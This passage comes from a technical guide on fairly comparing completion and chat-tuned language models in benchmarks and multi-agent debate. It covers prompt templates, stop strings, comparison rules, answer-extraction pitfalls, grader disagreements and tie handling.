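A tester can keep both the chat template and the scores if the server offers a completion endpoint for the chat-tuned model. The harness applies the template itself and sends the result as plain text. This is probably the best way to compare the two kinds of model, because both go through the same interface and scoring code, and the tester controls every token in both prompts.

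This comparison is hard to arrange with the newest commercial models. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, uses OpenAI's chat endpoint for GPT-4 models and a newer message-based interface, Responses, for GPT-5 and later models, including GPT-6, according to UK AISI's *Model Providers*. The May 2026 release of EleutherAI's harness gives davinci-002, a completion model from 2023, as its example for OpenAI's completion endpoint. Comparing davinci-002 with GPT-6 would reveal very little about chat tuning, because so much else changed in those years.

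Open-weight models are more practical, because testers can run them on their own servers with both kinds of endpoint. Qwen gives its completion models the suffix "Base" and its chat-tuned models "Instruct" or "Thinking". Not every developer releases both types. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* that Microsoft withheld the completion versions of Phi-3 and Phi-4 for safety reasons.

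### A debate round in both forms

The chest problem from the original debate experiments shows how the two versions of a second round differ. Solver 1 has answered 225, and solver 2 has given the correct answer, 595.

For a chat-tuned model, solver 1's conversation contains a user message with the problem, an assistant message with its own solution, and a second user message with solver 2's solution and a request to revise. With more agents, the other solvers' solutions all go into that second user message, since Meta's *Llama 3* format alternates user and assistant messages.

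The user role doesn't show whether a message came from a person or another agent, so the message text has to include where the solutions came from. OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents, puts a marker in front of text from another session but leaves the role as "user", because the model providers expect that role.

For a completion model, the same material becomes a document that breaks off where solver 1's revision should begin:

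```
Two solvers worked on this problem separately. Each then read
the other's solution and wrote a revised one.

Problem: A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than
diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems
does it hold?

First solution by solver 1: [full text] The answer is 225.

First solution by solver 2: There are 175 - 35 = 140 rubies and
2 x 140 = 280 emeralds. 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. The answer is 595.

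Revised solution by solver 1:
```

Solver 2's prompt contains the same two solutions but ends with Solver 2's label. A completion model will usually need one or two finished examples of such a document earlier in the prompt to show what a revision looks like. Those examples can bias the result. If the first solver changes its answer in every example, the model may copy that pattern whether or not the other solution is better, so the examples should include some solvers that keep their answers.

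Even when the two versions contain the same words, the chat template marks solver 1's first solution as the model's own earlier reply, while the document identifies it only by a label. This could partly explain a difference in how often the two models change their answers.

A model with a thinking section may lose its earlier reasoning between rounds. Qwen's developers advise keeping the thinking section only for the latest turn, except in some uses of tools, and vLLM, a program for serving models, drops the earlier reasoning of gpt-oss models once they have given a final answer. In the second round, an agent then sees its first answer but not the reasoning behind it. If the script passes on only final replies, the other agents don't see that reasoning either. Du and colleagues got lower scores when agents saw only each other's final answers, so the first prompt should ask for an explanation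 in the reply itself.

A script using OpenAI's Responses interface can continue a conversation by giving the previous response's identifier, but OpenAI's *Compact a response* specifies that the system-level instructions don't carry over. A script that sends them only once will run every round after the first without them.

### Failures and how to recognise them

Most of these mistakes don't stop the program. They produce a score that looks plausible, and only the saved replies reveal the problem.

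| What goes wrong | What the log shows | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| A completion model writes the other agents' revisions | Another solver's label inside the reply | No stop string for the labels |
| A completion model invents a new question | A second "Problem:" or "Question:" after the answer | No stop string for that heading |
| A chat-tuned model extends the user's message | A reply that starts with more instructions or options | Missing cue to reply |
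| A chat-tuned model writes the next user message | The stray word "user" partway through a reply | The program is waiting for the wrong end token |
| The reply breaks off before the answer | Many replies of exactly the same length, or thinking sections that never close | Length limit too low |
| The reply is empty | A blank entry | A stop string that matches the first thing the model writes |
| Answers lose their format after the first round | Boxed numbers in round one only | Instructions not sent again |

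Writing the other agents' lines is the worst of these for a debate. Suppose solver 1 revises its answer to 560, which is wrong, then also writes a revision for solver 2 that ends on the correct answer, 595. A program that takes the last number in the reply records 595 for solver 1, so the debate appears to have corrected an error that solver 1 still makes. If there is a third round, the script also passes the invented revision to the real solver 2 as part of solver 1's answer.

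### Checks before a run

The most useful check is to read the exact prompts. In the harness, `--write_out` prints the first few prompts and `--log_samples` saves every input and output (EleutherAI, *CLI Reference*). In a debate, the tester should read at least one prompt from each round for each kind of model, because mistakes in the revision request don't appear in round one.

Documentation is no substitute for this. Hugging Face's guide gives Llama as an example of a model with no special tokens before its reply. That fits Llama 2, judging by the prompt printed in Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024), but Llama 3.1 has an assistant header before the reply. The template supplied with a model can also be wrong. In Hugging Face's *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user of gpt-oss-120b reported several differences between its template and OpenAI's published format,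 mostly in the parts for tool use.

The template for Llama 3.1 already includes the start-of-text token, and the tokeniser may add another when it converts the text into tokens. The printed prompt would still look correct, so the tester has to print the list of token numbers and check whether it begins with the same number twice. Hugging Face recommends applying the template and converting to tokens in one step, or else turning off the tokeniser's automatic special tokens. Qwen has no start token, so even one would be an error.

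Stop strings need their own test. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that in the harness's configuration files, a line break written in single quotes, as `'\n'`, is read as a backslash followed by the letter n. A model will almost never write that, so its reply continues past the line break where it should have stopped. Double quotes give a real line break. The same guide recommends setting the number of few-shot examples explicitly, because omitting it can give a different number from setting it to zero.

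The last step is to run about ten questions, using `--limit 10`, and read every reply in full. Ten questions are too few for a reliable score, and EleutherAI says never to report results from such a run, but they are usually enough to show if a model doesn't stop or a reply ends before the answer.

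## Choosing a rule for comparing chat-tuned and completion models

Changing only the text around a question can raise a model's score from zero to a respectable level. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two completion models that specialise in mathematics the same problems in four formats. The problems came from MATH-500 and four other sets, and the scores below are averages over all five sets.

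| Format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The R1 template comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a completion model. The template is ordinary text that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant, with an instruction to put the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The Qwen template is ChatML with an instruction to reason step by step and box the answer.

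One entry behind the 38.2% average is a misprint. For the 7B model without a template, the published table lists 0.2 for AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. The average comes to 38.2% only if that score is about 20%, or six problems, so 0.2 is almost certainly a proportion in a column of percentages.

Leaving out the template isn't best for every completion model. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether replies were attempts to answer. Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question when given no template, but Llama and DeepSeek models tried more often with the R1 template. They suggest this is because Qwen's training text included questions joined directly to their answers. An experiment with a small Llama model fits this explanation. After further training on such text, the model's MATH-500 score fell from 18.4% to 0.6%, apparently under the R1 template, and reinforcement learning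 then raised it to 50.0%.

The starting format also decides how large a training gain looks. Reinforcement learning turned Qwen2.5-Math-7B into a model called Oat-Zero-7B, which averages 51.4% on the same five sets. The gain over the original model is

- 51.4 − 0.0 = 51.4 points from the R1 template
- 51.4 − 26.5 = 24.9 points from the Qwen template
- 51.4 − 38.2 = 13.2 points from the question alone

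The trained model is the same in all three lines. Liu and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model separately under the R1 template, the Qwen template and no template. With suitable training problems, it reached about 40% each time. Under the R1 template, it gained about 32 points, but about 25 of those only brought it back to the score it had before training when given the question without a template.

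A method that doesn't train the model can benefit in the same way. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) re-ran a method in which a small network chooses which of a model's layers to skip or repeat for each question. In the original set-up, the method's gain came only from repairing the answers' format. With a prompt that already fixed the format, the network's first choice was to run the model normally. Gains from debate could also come from repairing the format.

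### Four scores and four rules

Suppose a tester runs a completion model and its chat-tuned version on the same questions, once as plain text and once with the chat template, and gets these made-up scores:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Completion model | 60 | 40 |
| Chat-tuned model | 66 | 72 |

The chat-tuned model's lead depends on the comparison rule. If both models must get identical text, the chat-tuned model leads by 6 points with plain text and 32 with the template. If each model gets its native format, the lead is 72 − 60 = 12 points. Comparing each model's best score also gives 12, because both models do best in their native formats in this example.

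The fourth rule is to report all four scores. They show what the 12 points consist of:

72 − 60 = (66 − 60) + (72 − 66)

The chat-tuned model scores six points higher than the completion model on plain text, and the template adds another six to its score. A tester with only the two native scores couldn't tell this case from one in which the template had no effect and the models were 12 points apart on plain text.

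### Identical text for both models

Giving both models identical text ensures that no difference between prompts can explain the result. For mathematics, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare completion models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Both got the same zero-shot prompt, the same sampling settings and up to 16,384 tokens. Researchers often give completion models solved examples, but Yue and colleagues left them out because examples might affect the reasoning as well as the format.

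Yue and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. The trained models were ahead with one try, but the completion models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of problems, the 32B completion model led by about nine points at k = 128. They conclude that training made correct solutions more frequent without extending the range of problems the model could solve.

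A model given many tries can also reach a correct answer by guessing. To check for this, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model had solved. The completion model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25.

But an identical prompt can still favor one model. Yue and colleagues used the prompt from the reinforcement learning, or else the benchmark's default, so the trained models often had thousands of chances to adapt to it. Liu and colleagues trained one of these models, Oat-Zero-7B, with the Qwen template. Its original model scored almost 12 points lower with that template than with the question alone, so part of Oat-Zero-7B's lead on a single try may come from the prompt.

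The result with many tries is harder to attribute to the prompt. The completion models did better, even though the prompt favoured the trained models if it favoured either group. A shared prompt is most convincing when the model it suits less does better.

When it isn't clear which model a shared prompt suits, one check is to repeat the test with a different prompt. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how closely the preferences of Qwen2.5 models matched a reference ordering. The first run gave completion and chat-tuned models the same plain prompts, and the second used Qwen's chat template. The chat-tuned model scored higher at every size in both runs. The measured margins were less stable, and those of the 3B and 7B chat-tuned models were much larger with the template.

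### Each model in its native format

Someone deciding which model to use has little reason to care how a chat-tuned model handles raw text. The native-format rule gives each model the kind of prompt it would get in practice, so its results come closest to what users will see. But the rule can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt, as the 12-point gap above illustrates.

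It's also not entirely clear what a completion model's native format is. Prompts traditionally include solved examples, but a question without examples is just as much ordinary text. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the choice between them changes the score by 14 points.

Chat-tuned models have a clear native format, but it isn't always the best one. In *The Powerless Noise* (2026), a study of whether irrelevant documents in a prompt can improve a model's answers, the chat template substantially lowered Llama 2's accuracy. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used models' replies to work out which models are related, for instance because one is a fine-tuned version of the other. Leaving out chat templates raised their accuracy by one to three points, which is less than the variation between runs. They also argue that leaving templates out is fairer when a comparison includes both chat-tuned and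 completion models. Their accuracy result is weak evidence about question answering, since replies can reveal a model's ancestry even when they are poor answers.

Some of the harm that templates seem to do comes from other settings. In *The Powerless Noise*, Llama 2 often began a formatted reply and reached the length limit before it got to the answer. Another model's results changed direction:

| | No documents | 14 documents |
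|---|---|---|
| Without the chat template | 14.62% | 67.93% |
| With the chat template | 67.53% | 35.15% |

The documents seem to improve scores greatly without the template and lower them greatly with it. Raising the length limit made results much more stable, and Llama 3 then scored 77.74% with no documents and 80.77% with 14. Debate prompts grow with every round, so a similar problem may appear only after the first round.

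Other evidence favours templates. In *The Price of Format* (2025), models wrote 32 replies to each of 805 open-ended questions, and a second model trained to score replies picked the best. Simple prompts without the template produced more varied replies, but the best ones weren't as good as those from the full template. Instructions in ordinary language, without any special tokens, did better than the full template. So dropping the special tokens may not reduce quality if the prompt still makes clear what the model should do. The extra variety from simple prompts could also be useful in a vote or a debate.

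### The best of several formats

A model can answer a question correctly in one format and fail it in another. To allow for this, the best-of-several rule takes each model's highest score across more than one format. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) made this rule part of a standard for testing completion models. The standard covers ten multiple-choice tests, with five fixed examples for each test and two forms of every question.

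In the lettered-choice form, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. The cloze form leaves the options out:

```
Question: Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?
Answer:
```

Log-likelihood scoring then selects from "Oxygen", "Nitrogen", "Carbon dioxide" and "Helium". A completion model can do well on this format without having learned how lettered lists work. But it cannot compare the options, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense on its own.

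Cloze scoring needs a correction for length, because every extra token lowers the probability of an answer. The program can divide the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters in the answer. It can also subtract how probable the answer would be without the question:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | "Answer:")

This last version helps when the right answer has unusual wording. A model may give "whirlpool bath" a low probability only because it's a rarer phrase than "bathtub", and the subtraction cancels that out. Gu and colleagues compared these corrections on 15 models and chose one for each test to use on all of them. This usually lowered scores by less than a point compared with using the best correction for each model.

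The cloze form suits weaker models, and the lettered form suits stronger ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the eight weakest models did little better than guessing with letters, but their cloze scores showed some knowledge. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with the cloze form. Gu and colleagues also followed OLMo-7B-0424 through its training. It scored at guessing level on lettered MMLU questions until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, but its cloze scores showed some knowledge well before that.

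Scores from different forms can't be compared, and published tables don't always make the form clear. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used the cloze form, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% on ARC-Challenge and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%. Meta used answer letters and reported 67.6% for Llama 2 13B and 78.6% for Llama 3 8B. The newer model leads by less than one point with the cloze form and by 11 points with letters.

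Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, found that the better form also depends on the test. They ran 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on eight tests in both forms, without solved examples. These are the average scores:

| Test | Lettered choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
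| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The first five tests contain questions, many of which only make sense alongside their options ("Which of the following..."). The last three require a continuation, such as what happens after a man puts bread in a toaster, which is the kind of prediction language models learn first. Giving the models up to ten solved examples reduced the gaps but often didn't close them.

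Prompt wording may explain part of the HellaSwag gap. Lee and colleagues put the lettered options right after an unfinished sentence, then added the word "Completion:". The OLMES version tells the model to choose the best continuation and gives five examples. In the OLMES study, the strongest models did about as well with letters as with the cloze form.

Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose the better form for each question, and compared the result with using whichever single form was better for the whole test. Training it on people's judgements about which form suited a question lowered scores on nearly every test, by an average of 17 points on OpenBookQA. Training it on the models' own results raised scores by 7.4 points on PIQA, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 5.7 on HellaSwag, but lowered them by 1.2 on MMLU.

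These gains may be inflated. According to the paper, the classifier's input includes "the index of the answer" along with the question and options. If that means the correct answer, the classifier could learn to choose the form in which the model is likely to get the question right. The results for Qwen3-0.6B make this hard to rule out. On WinoGrande, where every question has two options, the model scored 52.9% with its better single form, which is close to guessing, and 81.2% when the classifier chose the form. The averages in the table don't involve the classifier, so this doubt doesn't affect them.

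Choosing the highest score tends to overstate a model's accuracy, even when nothing leaks. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% in every format and the test has 500 questions. Each score then has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the higher of two scores will be about 1.3 points too high on average, and the highest of five about 2.6 points too high. In practice the inflation is smaller, because the questions are the same and the errors are therefore partly correlated. Still, trying five prompts on the completion model and only one on the chat-tuned model gives the completion model an advantage. Testers can avoid these problems by trying the same number of formats on each model, choosing between them on one set of questions and reporting scores on another.

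Soft-prompt tuning would be a more elaborate way to give each model a suitable format. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed before the question, where the vectors for words would normally be. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the model's weights. Each model would get a prompt fitted to it using the same few examples and the same number of training steps, so nobody would have to guess the right wording. But it is hard to know when to stop, because training that teaches the answer format can also teach the task. Soft-prompt tuning also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

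### All four combinations of model and format

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) applied the full design to 120 pairs of models, each a completion model and a chat-tuned model from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. Each prompt described the game and its history and ended partway through a line of structured data, where the next word had to be a decision such as "accept" or "reject". The program compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible decisions, and the model in each pair whose predictions correlated better with people's decisions won.

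| Format | Wins for completion models per chat-tuned win |
|---|---|
| Each model's native format | 9.7 |
| Plain text for both | 5.0 |
| Chat template for both | 5.3 |

When both models use the same prompt format, the completion model wins by a wide margin, even if the format is a chat template it never trained on. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the models' weights and not from the prompt. That seems right about which kind of model wins, but the size of the advantage varies with the format. The completion model wins 91% of comparisons when each model uses its native format, and about 83% or 84% when they share one. Some of that difference could come from a change in which pairs were counted. Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the available decisions, and changing the format can move a model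 across that threshold.

In their native formats, the chat-tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. These results help to rule out the possibility that the template just makes chat-tuned models worse at this kind of prediction, because then they should have lost on these tasks as well.

When Shapira and colleagues replaced the structured ending of the plain-text prompt with a looser one, the probability that the completion models assigned to the available decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. The four-way design shows how two formats affect two models, but researchers still have to choose formats in which both models can do the task. These ratios also come from predicting what people will do, which is very different from answering questions correctly, so they don't carry over to GSM8K or MMLU.

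### A 33-point lead for completion models

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested eight pairs of chat-tuned and completion models on GSM8K, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 tries was right. Without solved examples in the prompt, the completion model scored higher in seven of the eight pairs, by up to 32.67 points.

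| Model pair | Chat-tuned, no examples | Completion, no examples | Chat-tuned, 8 examples | Completion, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.84% | 86.50% | 85.82% | 83.25% |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.02% | 86.50% | 90.07% | 93.25% |
| Llama-3B | 61.86% | 56.71% | 81.27% | 73.92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.93% | 97.65% | 96.06% | 92.95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.02% | 97.72% | 97.42% | 96.21% |
| Llama3-70B | 58.15% | 90.82% | 91.51% | 95.37% |
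| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.90% | 96.59% | 95.83% | 97.12% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.63% | 98.86% | 95.83% | 97.88% |

Munjal and colleagues take this to mean that chat-tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns, but the chat-tuned and completion models were given different tests.

The first difference was in how the program produced each model's 20 tries. For completion models, it started one solution from each of the 20 most probable first tokens and continued greedily, which guarantees 20 different openings. For chat-tuned models, it sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. At that setting, a token that is twice as probable as its rival becomes about a million times as probable (2²⁰), so most of the 20 solutions will be nearly identical. Extra tries help much only if they differ. A model that solves a problem in one out of ten independent tries has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in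 20, but if the 20 solutions are nearly identical, its chance is hardly better than with one try.

The instructions and grading also differed. Chat-tuned models had to return structured data with their reasoning in one field and a short answer in another. A program repaired minor formatting errors and then read the answer field. For completion models, a small language model was used only to extract the first final answer from the reply. A correct solution in the wrong format could therefore count for a completion model but not for a chat-tuned one.

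Without examples, the chat-tuned Qwen3-0.6B beat the chat-tuned Kimi-K2, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters, by 17 points on school word problems. Eight solved examples then raised Kimi-K2's score from 67.63% to 95.83%. It's much more likely that the examples showed Kimi-K2 how to lay out its answer than that they taught it arithmetic.

The layout probably matters more here than the sampling. When Munjal and colleagues added examples, the 30-point gaps shrank to less than four points in either direction. If they left the sampling methods unchanged, the gaps shrank even though those methods still differed. This isn't a clean test, because scores near 100% leave little room for a sampling advantage to appear.

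Munjal and colleagues also report that completion models scored higher in six of the eight pairs on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, when the prompt contained no examples. But some of the figures look like copying errors. The completion versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories, and the one-example scores for the completion version of Qwen3-0.6B match the zero-example scores of Qwen3-8B in all seven. On MATH-500, the size of the gap between completion and chat-tuned models depended on which program graded the answers.

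The results support the narrower claim that most of the ability needed for GSM8K was there before chat tuning, since large completion models solve nearly every problem when given 20 varied tries and a lenient way of finding the answer. This agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. The results don't show that chat tuning damages reasoning, or that a user who wants one answer should prefer a completion model. Munjal and colleagues make no causal claims about tuning, and they leave identical sampling for both kinds of model to future work. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless cite Munjal and colleagues for the broader claim that completion models outperform chat-tuned ones on reasoning benchmarks.

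A better test would use the same sampling method for both models, ask both for ordinary text, extract all the answers with the same program, and report accuracy on a single try as well as on 20. This wouldn't be expensive, but reading a hundred of Kimi-K2's zero-shot failures might answer the question sooner.

### Which rule suits which question

If the question is which model to deploy, the comparison should use each model's native format, the sampling settings and length limit that users will have, and normally one answer per question. A score for the best of 20 tries is relevant only if the finished system can recognise the right answer among the 20.

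A model's best score across several formats is a better guide to what it can do, because one unsuitable prompt can hide almost all of its ability. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 0.0% under the R1 template. Even the best score is only a lower limit, since an untried format might do better.

To measure the effect of training, a tester needs to run both a completion model and the chat-tuned model its developer made from it, each on plain text and with the chat template. If the chat-tuned model leads by similar amounts in both formats, the tester can reasonably attribute the lead to training. If it leads in one format and trails in the other, the main finding is that the effect depends on the format, which an average of the two results would hide.

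Identical text works best as a check on the other rules. It is enough by itself only when the shared format puts the winning model at a disadvantage, and the tester has to know the models well enough to tell whether it does. A study of debate needs eight scores instead of four, because each of the four combinations has to be tested with and without debate.

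## Reading and grading the answers

The tester needs a program to work out what each model answered. For multiple-choice questions, the program can either use log-likelihood scoring or search the model's written reply for the answer.

### Letter probabilities and written answers

On multiple-choice questions, testers often take as the model's answer whichever of A, B, C and D is most probable as the first token of its reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) traces this method to older completion models, which followed instructions too poorly for anyone to interpret what they wrote. The method works well after a few-shot prompt that ends in "Answer:", because the next token is almost always a letter.

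A chat-tuned model may open with "Sure" or "The correct answer is" instead of a letter. Suppose it gives "The" a probability of 0.97, "C" 0.002 and "A" 0.001. The program records C because it is the more probable letter, but the model would hardly ever start with a letter, and it may well go on to write that the correct answer is A.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often six chat-tuned models' written answers differed from their first-token choices. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama2-7b-Chat and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B. The Llama model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first-token choices. These scores are much closer than the rate of disagreement would suggest because both methods were often wrong on the same question. On opinion-survey questions, telling models to start with a letter usually reduced the disagreement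 but didn't eliminate it. When Llama2-70b-Chat was shown a sample ending in "Answer: C", its first-token choice was C about 85% of the time.

Newer models have the same problem. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 77.2% on written answers with the chat template and 75.8% on option probabilities after a plain few-shot prompt. It scored 21.1%, worse than guessing, when the program read letter probabilities at the first position after the chat template. The gap between written answers and probabilities read after a template was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so there is no standard correction. Verma didn't isolate the cause, but for Qwen3, a thinking section at the start of the reply would be enough to put a special token where the program read the letter probabilities.

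Scoring some models by log-likelihood and others by their written answers is risky. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) used log-likelihoods for open-weight models and written answers for closed ones, whose probabilities weren't available, so part of any gap between the two groups could come from the scoring. Debating agents have to write replies, so the single agent they are compared with should be scored on written answers too.

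The title of Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, seems to say that the two methods diverge as models grow. The result is narrower than that. They turned every option of 88,910 questions into a statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and took the statement with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

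Across 95 models, the accuracy of this statement ranking rose slowly with size, and chat tuning hardly changed it. Accuracy on written answers rose steeply, and it overtook the accuracy of statement ranking at smaller sizes in chat-tuned models than in completion models. But in ordinary log-likelihood scoring, the prompt includes the question and all the options. In a control experiment on 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues found no significant difference between how fast accuracy improved with size under ordinary scoring and on written answers.

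Some of the chat-tuned models' advantage on written answers may also come from how answers were extracted from the replies. Replies could be up to 15 tokens long, and a reply containing more than one answer counted as an error. That rule probably penalised completion models that answered correctly and then kept writing.

### How an extraction rule works and fails

Most extraction rules are regular expressions, patterns such as "the words 'answer is' followed by a number". The program finds the matching text, puts it in a standard form so that "$18.00" and "18" count as equal, and compares it with the reference answer.

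Verma applied three rules to one saved set of GSM8K replies from Qwen3-8B:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 90.37% |
| Number after the marker #### | 87.87% |
| Number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 54.59% |

The third rule, the most permissive, did worst because it sometimes matched an intermediate step of the arithmetic. The model's replies were identical in all three rows.

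Rules for reading answers fail much more often for some models than for others. This distorts a comparison more than equal failure rates would, since those would lower every model's score. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 chat-tuned models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. On mathematics, Llama-3 70B got the format wrong more than 60% of the time and lost 29 points as a result. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 32B nearly always used the right format but still lost 23 points, because the text after the label didn't exactly match the reference. It dropped about 18 places in the ranking, while the much smaller Qwen3 4B lost only three points.

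Fallback rules, which apply when the main pattern finds nothing, can record an answer that the model never gave. *ABCD* (2026) describes a fallback rule for MMLU-Pro that takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J. A reply that ends "I cannot decide" therefore counts as choosing option I. Most models in that study used the expected wording over 95% of the time, but two DeepSeek models did so only about 70–80% of the time, so they would have depended on the fallback far more.

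Numbers cause similar trouble. In the GSM8K script that Du and colleagues released, the pattern for a boxed answer allows digits and a few symbols but no words. If an agent puts "1,200 dollars" in the box, the script falls back to the last run of digits in the reply and extracts 200. With a thinking model, a parser can also match something in the thinking section, as in an example from *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), so it's safer to remove that section first.

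### Two graders for the same mathematics

MATH-500 answers can be fractions, intervals or whole expressions, so a grader has to recognise different ways of writing the same answer. Munjal and colleagues marked their models' answers with a standard rule-based grader and with Math-Verify, a Hugging Face program that tries to parse the model's answer and the reference answer as mathematics. The table gives the chat-tuned model's lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where the completion model was ahead.

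| Model pair | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama-3B | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The sign of the difference changed for Kimi-K2, but the gap was only two problems out of 500 in each direction. The Qwen3-14B result matters more because switching to Math-Verify cut the completion model's lead from 54 problems to four. The chat-tuned model's score rose from 78.0% to 84.4%, and the completion model's fell from 88.8% to 85.2%.

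Neither grader is reliable enough to settle the matter. Munjal and colleagues read some of the answers and found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct answer of ¼ because the model used a different LaTeX command for the fraction. Both graders rejected "C" where the reference answer was "(C)". The sensible next step would be to read the answers on which the graders disagree, which for the chat-tuned Qwen3-14B means at least 32 problems.

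### Replies that quote other agents

Replies in a debate can be harder to grade than a single agent's reply because they may repeat answers from earlier rounds. In the treasure-chest debate, agent 1's second reply mentions the first-round totals of 225 and 595 before it concludes 560. A rule that takes the first total it finds would record 225, an answer the agent had just abandoned.

Suppose five agents finish a debate on that problem, and the program looks for a number after the words "the answer is". The correct answer is 595.

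| Agent | End of its reply | First match | Last match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Solver 4 wrote that the answer is 225, but there are 140 rubies. The answer is 595." | 225 | 595 |
| 2 | "The answer is 595." | 595 | 595 |
| 3 | "I can't confirm that the answer is 225. By my count the answer is 595." | 225 | 595 |
| 4 | "I checked my work, and the answer is 225." | 225 | 225 |
| 5 | "The answer is 595. I don't accept that the answer is 225." | 595 | 225 |

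Extracting the first match from each reply makes 225 the majority answer by three votes to two, while extracting the last match makes it 595 by the same margin. Four of the five agents actually favoured 595, so the last-match rule still extracted the wrong answer from one reply.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, chose last-match extraction for this reason, after finding that agents in a debate routinely quote other agents before concluding. The code from Du and colleagues also searches backwards from the end of a reply. But its MMLU script takes the last single letter in parentheses, so if an agent answers (B) and then mentions f(x), the script records its answer as X.

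It is safer for the prompt to ask for a last line that starts with "FINAL:" and for the program to read only that line. Before passing a reply to the other agents, the program should replace the label with ordinary words so that they don't quote it. The single agent needs the same instruction, or clearer formatting will give the debate an advantage.

### Missing answers and ties

Some replies contain no answer that the program can find. Leaving them out rewards bad formatting. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 17 replies are unreadable, its accuracy is 70%, but dropping the 17 raises it to 70/83, or 84%. That number of unreadable replies is realistic, since *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped an average of 17% of responses because the answer or the model's stated confidence was missing.

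Du and colleagues' scripts handle missing answers differently for each task. The GSM8K script has a fault that can count a missing answer as correct. The arithmetic script drops a question if it can't read any agent's reply. The MMLU script gives the group zero whenever it can't read the last agent's reply, even if the other two agents agreed on the right answer.

A simple policy is to give an unreadable reply no vote and to count a group with no readable replies as wrong. Ferreira and colleagues also count such a group as wrong. Papers should also report the number of unreadable replies, since some can have causes that no extraction rule can fix. For example, an empty reply late in a debate may mean that the transcript no longer fits in the model's context window.

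Researchers should choose a rule for ties before they see the results. The program can pick at random among the tied answers or give partial credit, such as half a point when one of two tied answers is right. Both methods give the same score on average, but partial credit adds no noise. Du and colleagues' code takes the first tied answer in the list, which gives extra weight to whichever agent comes first.

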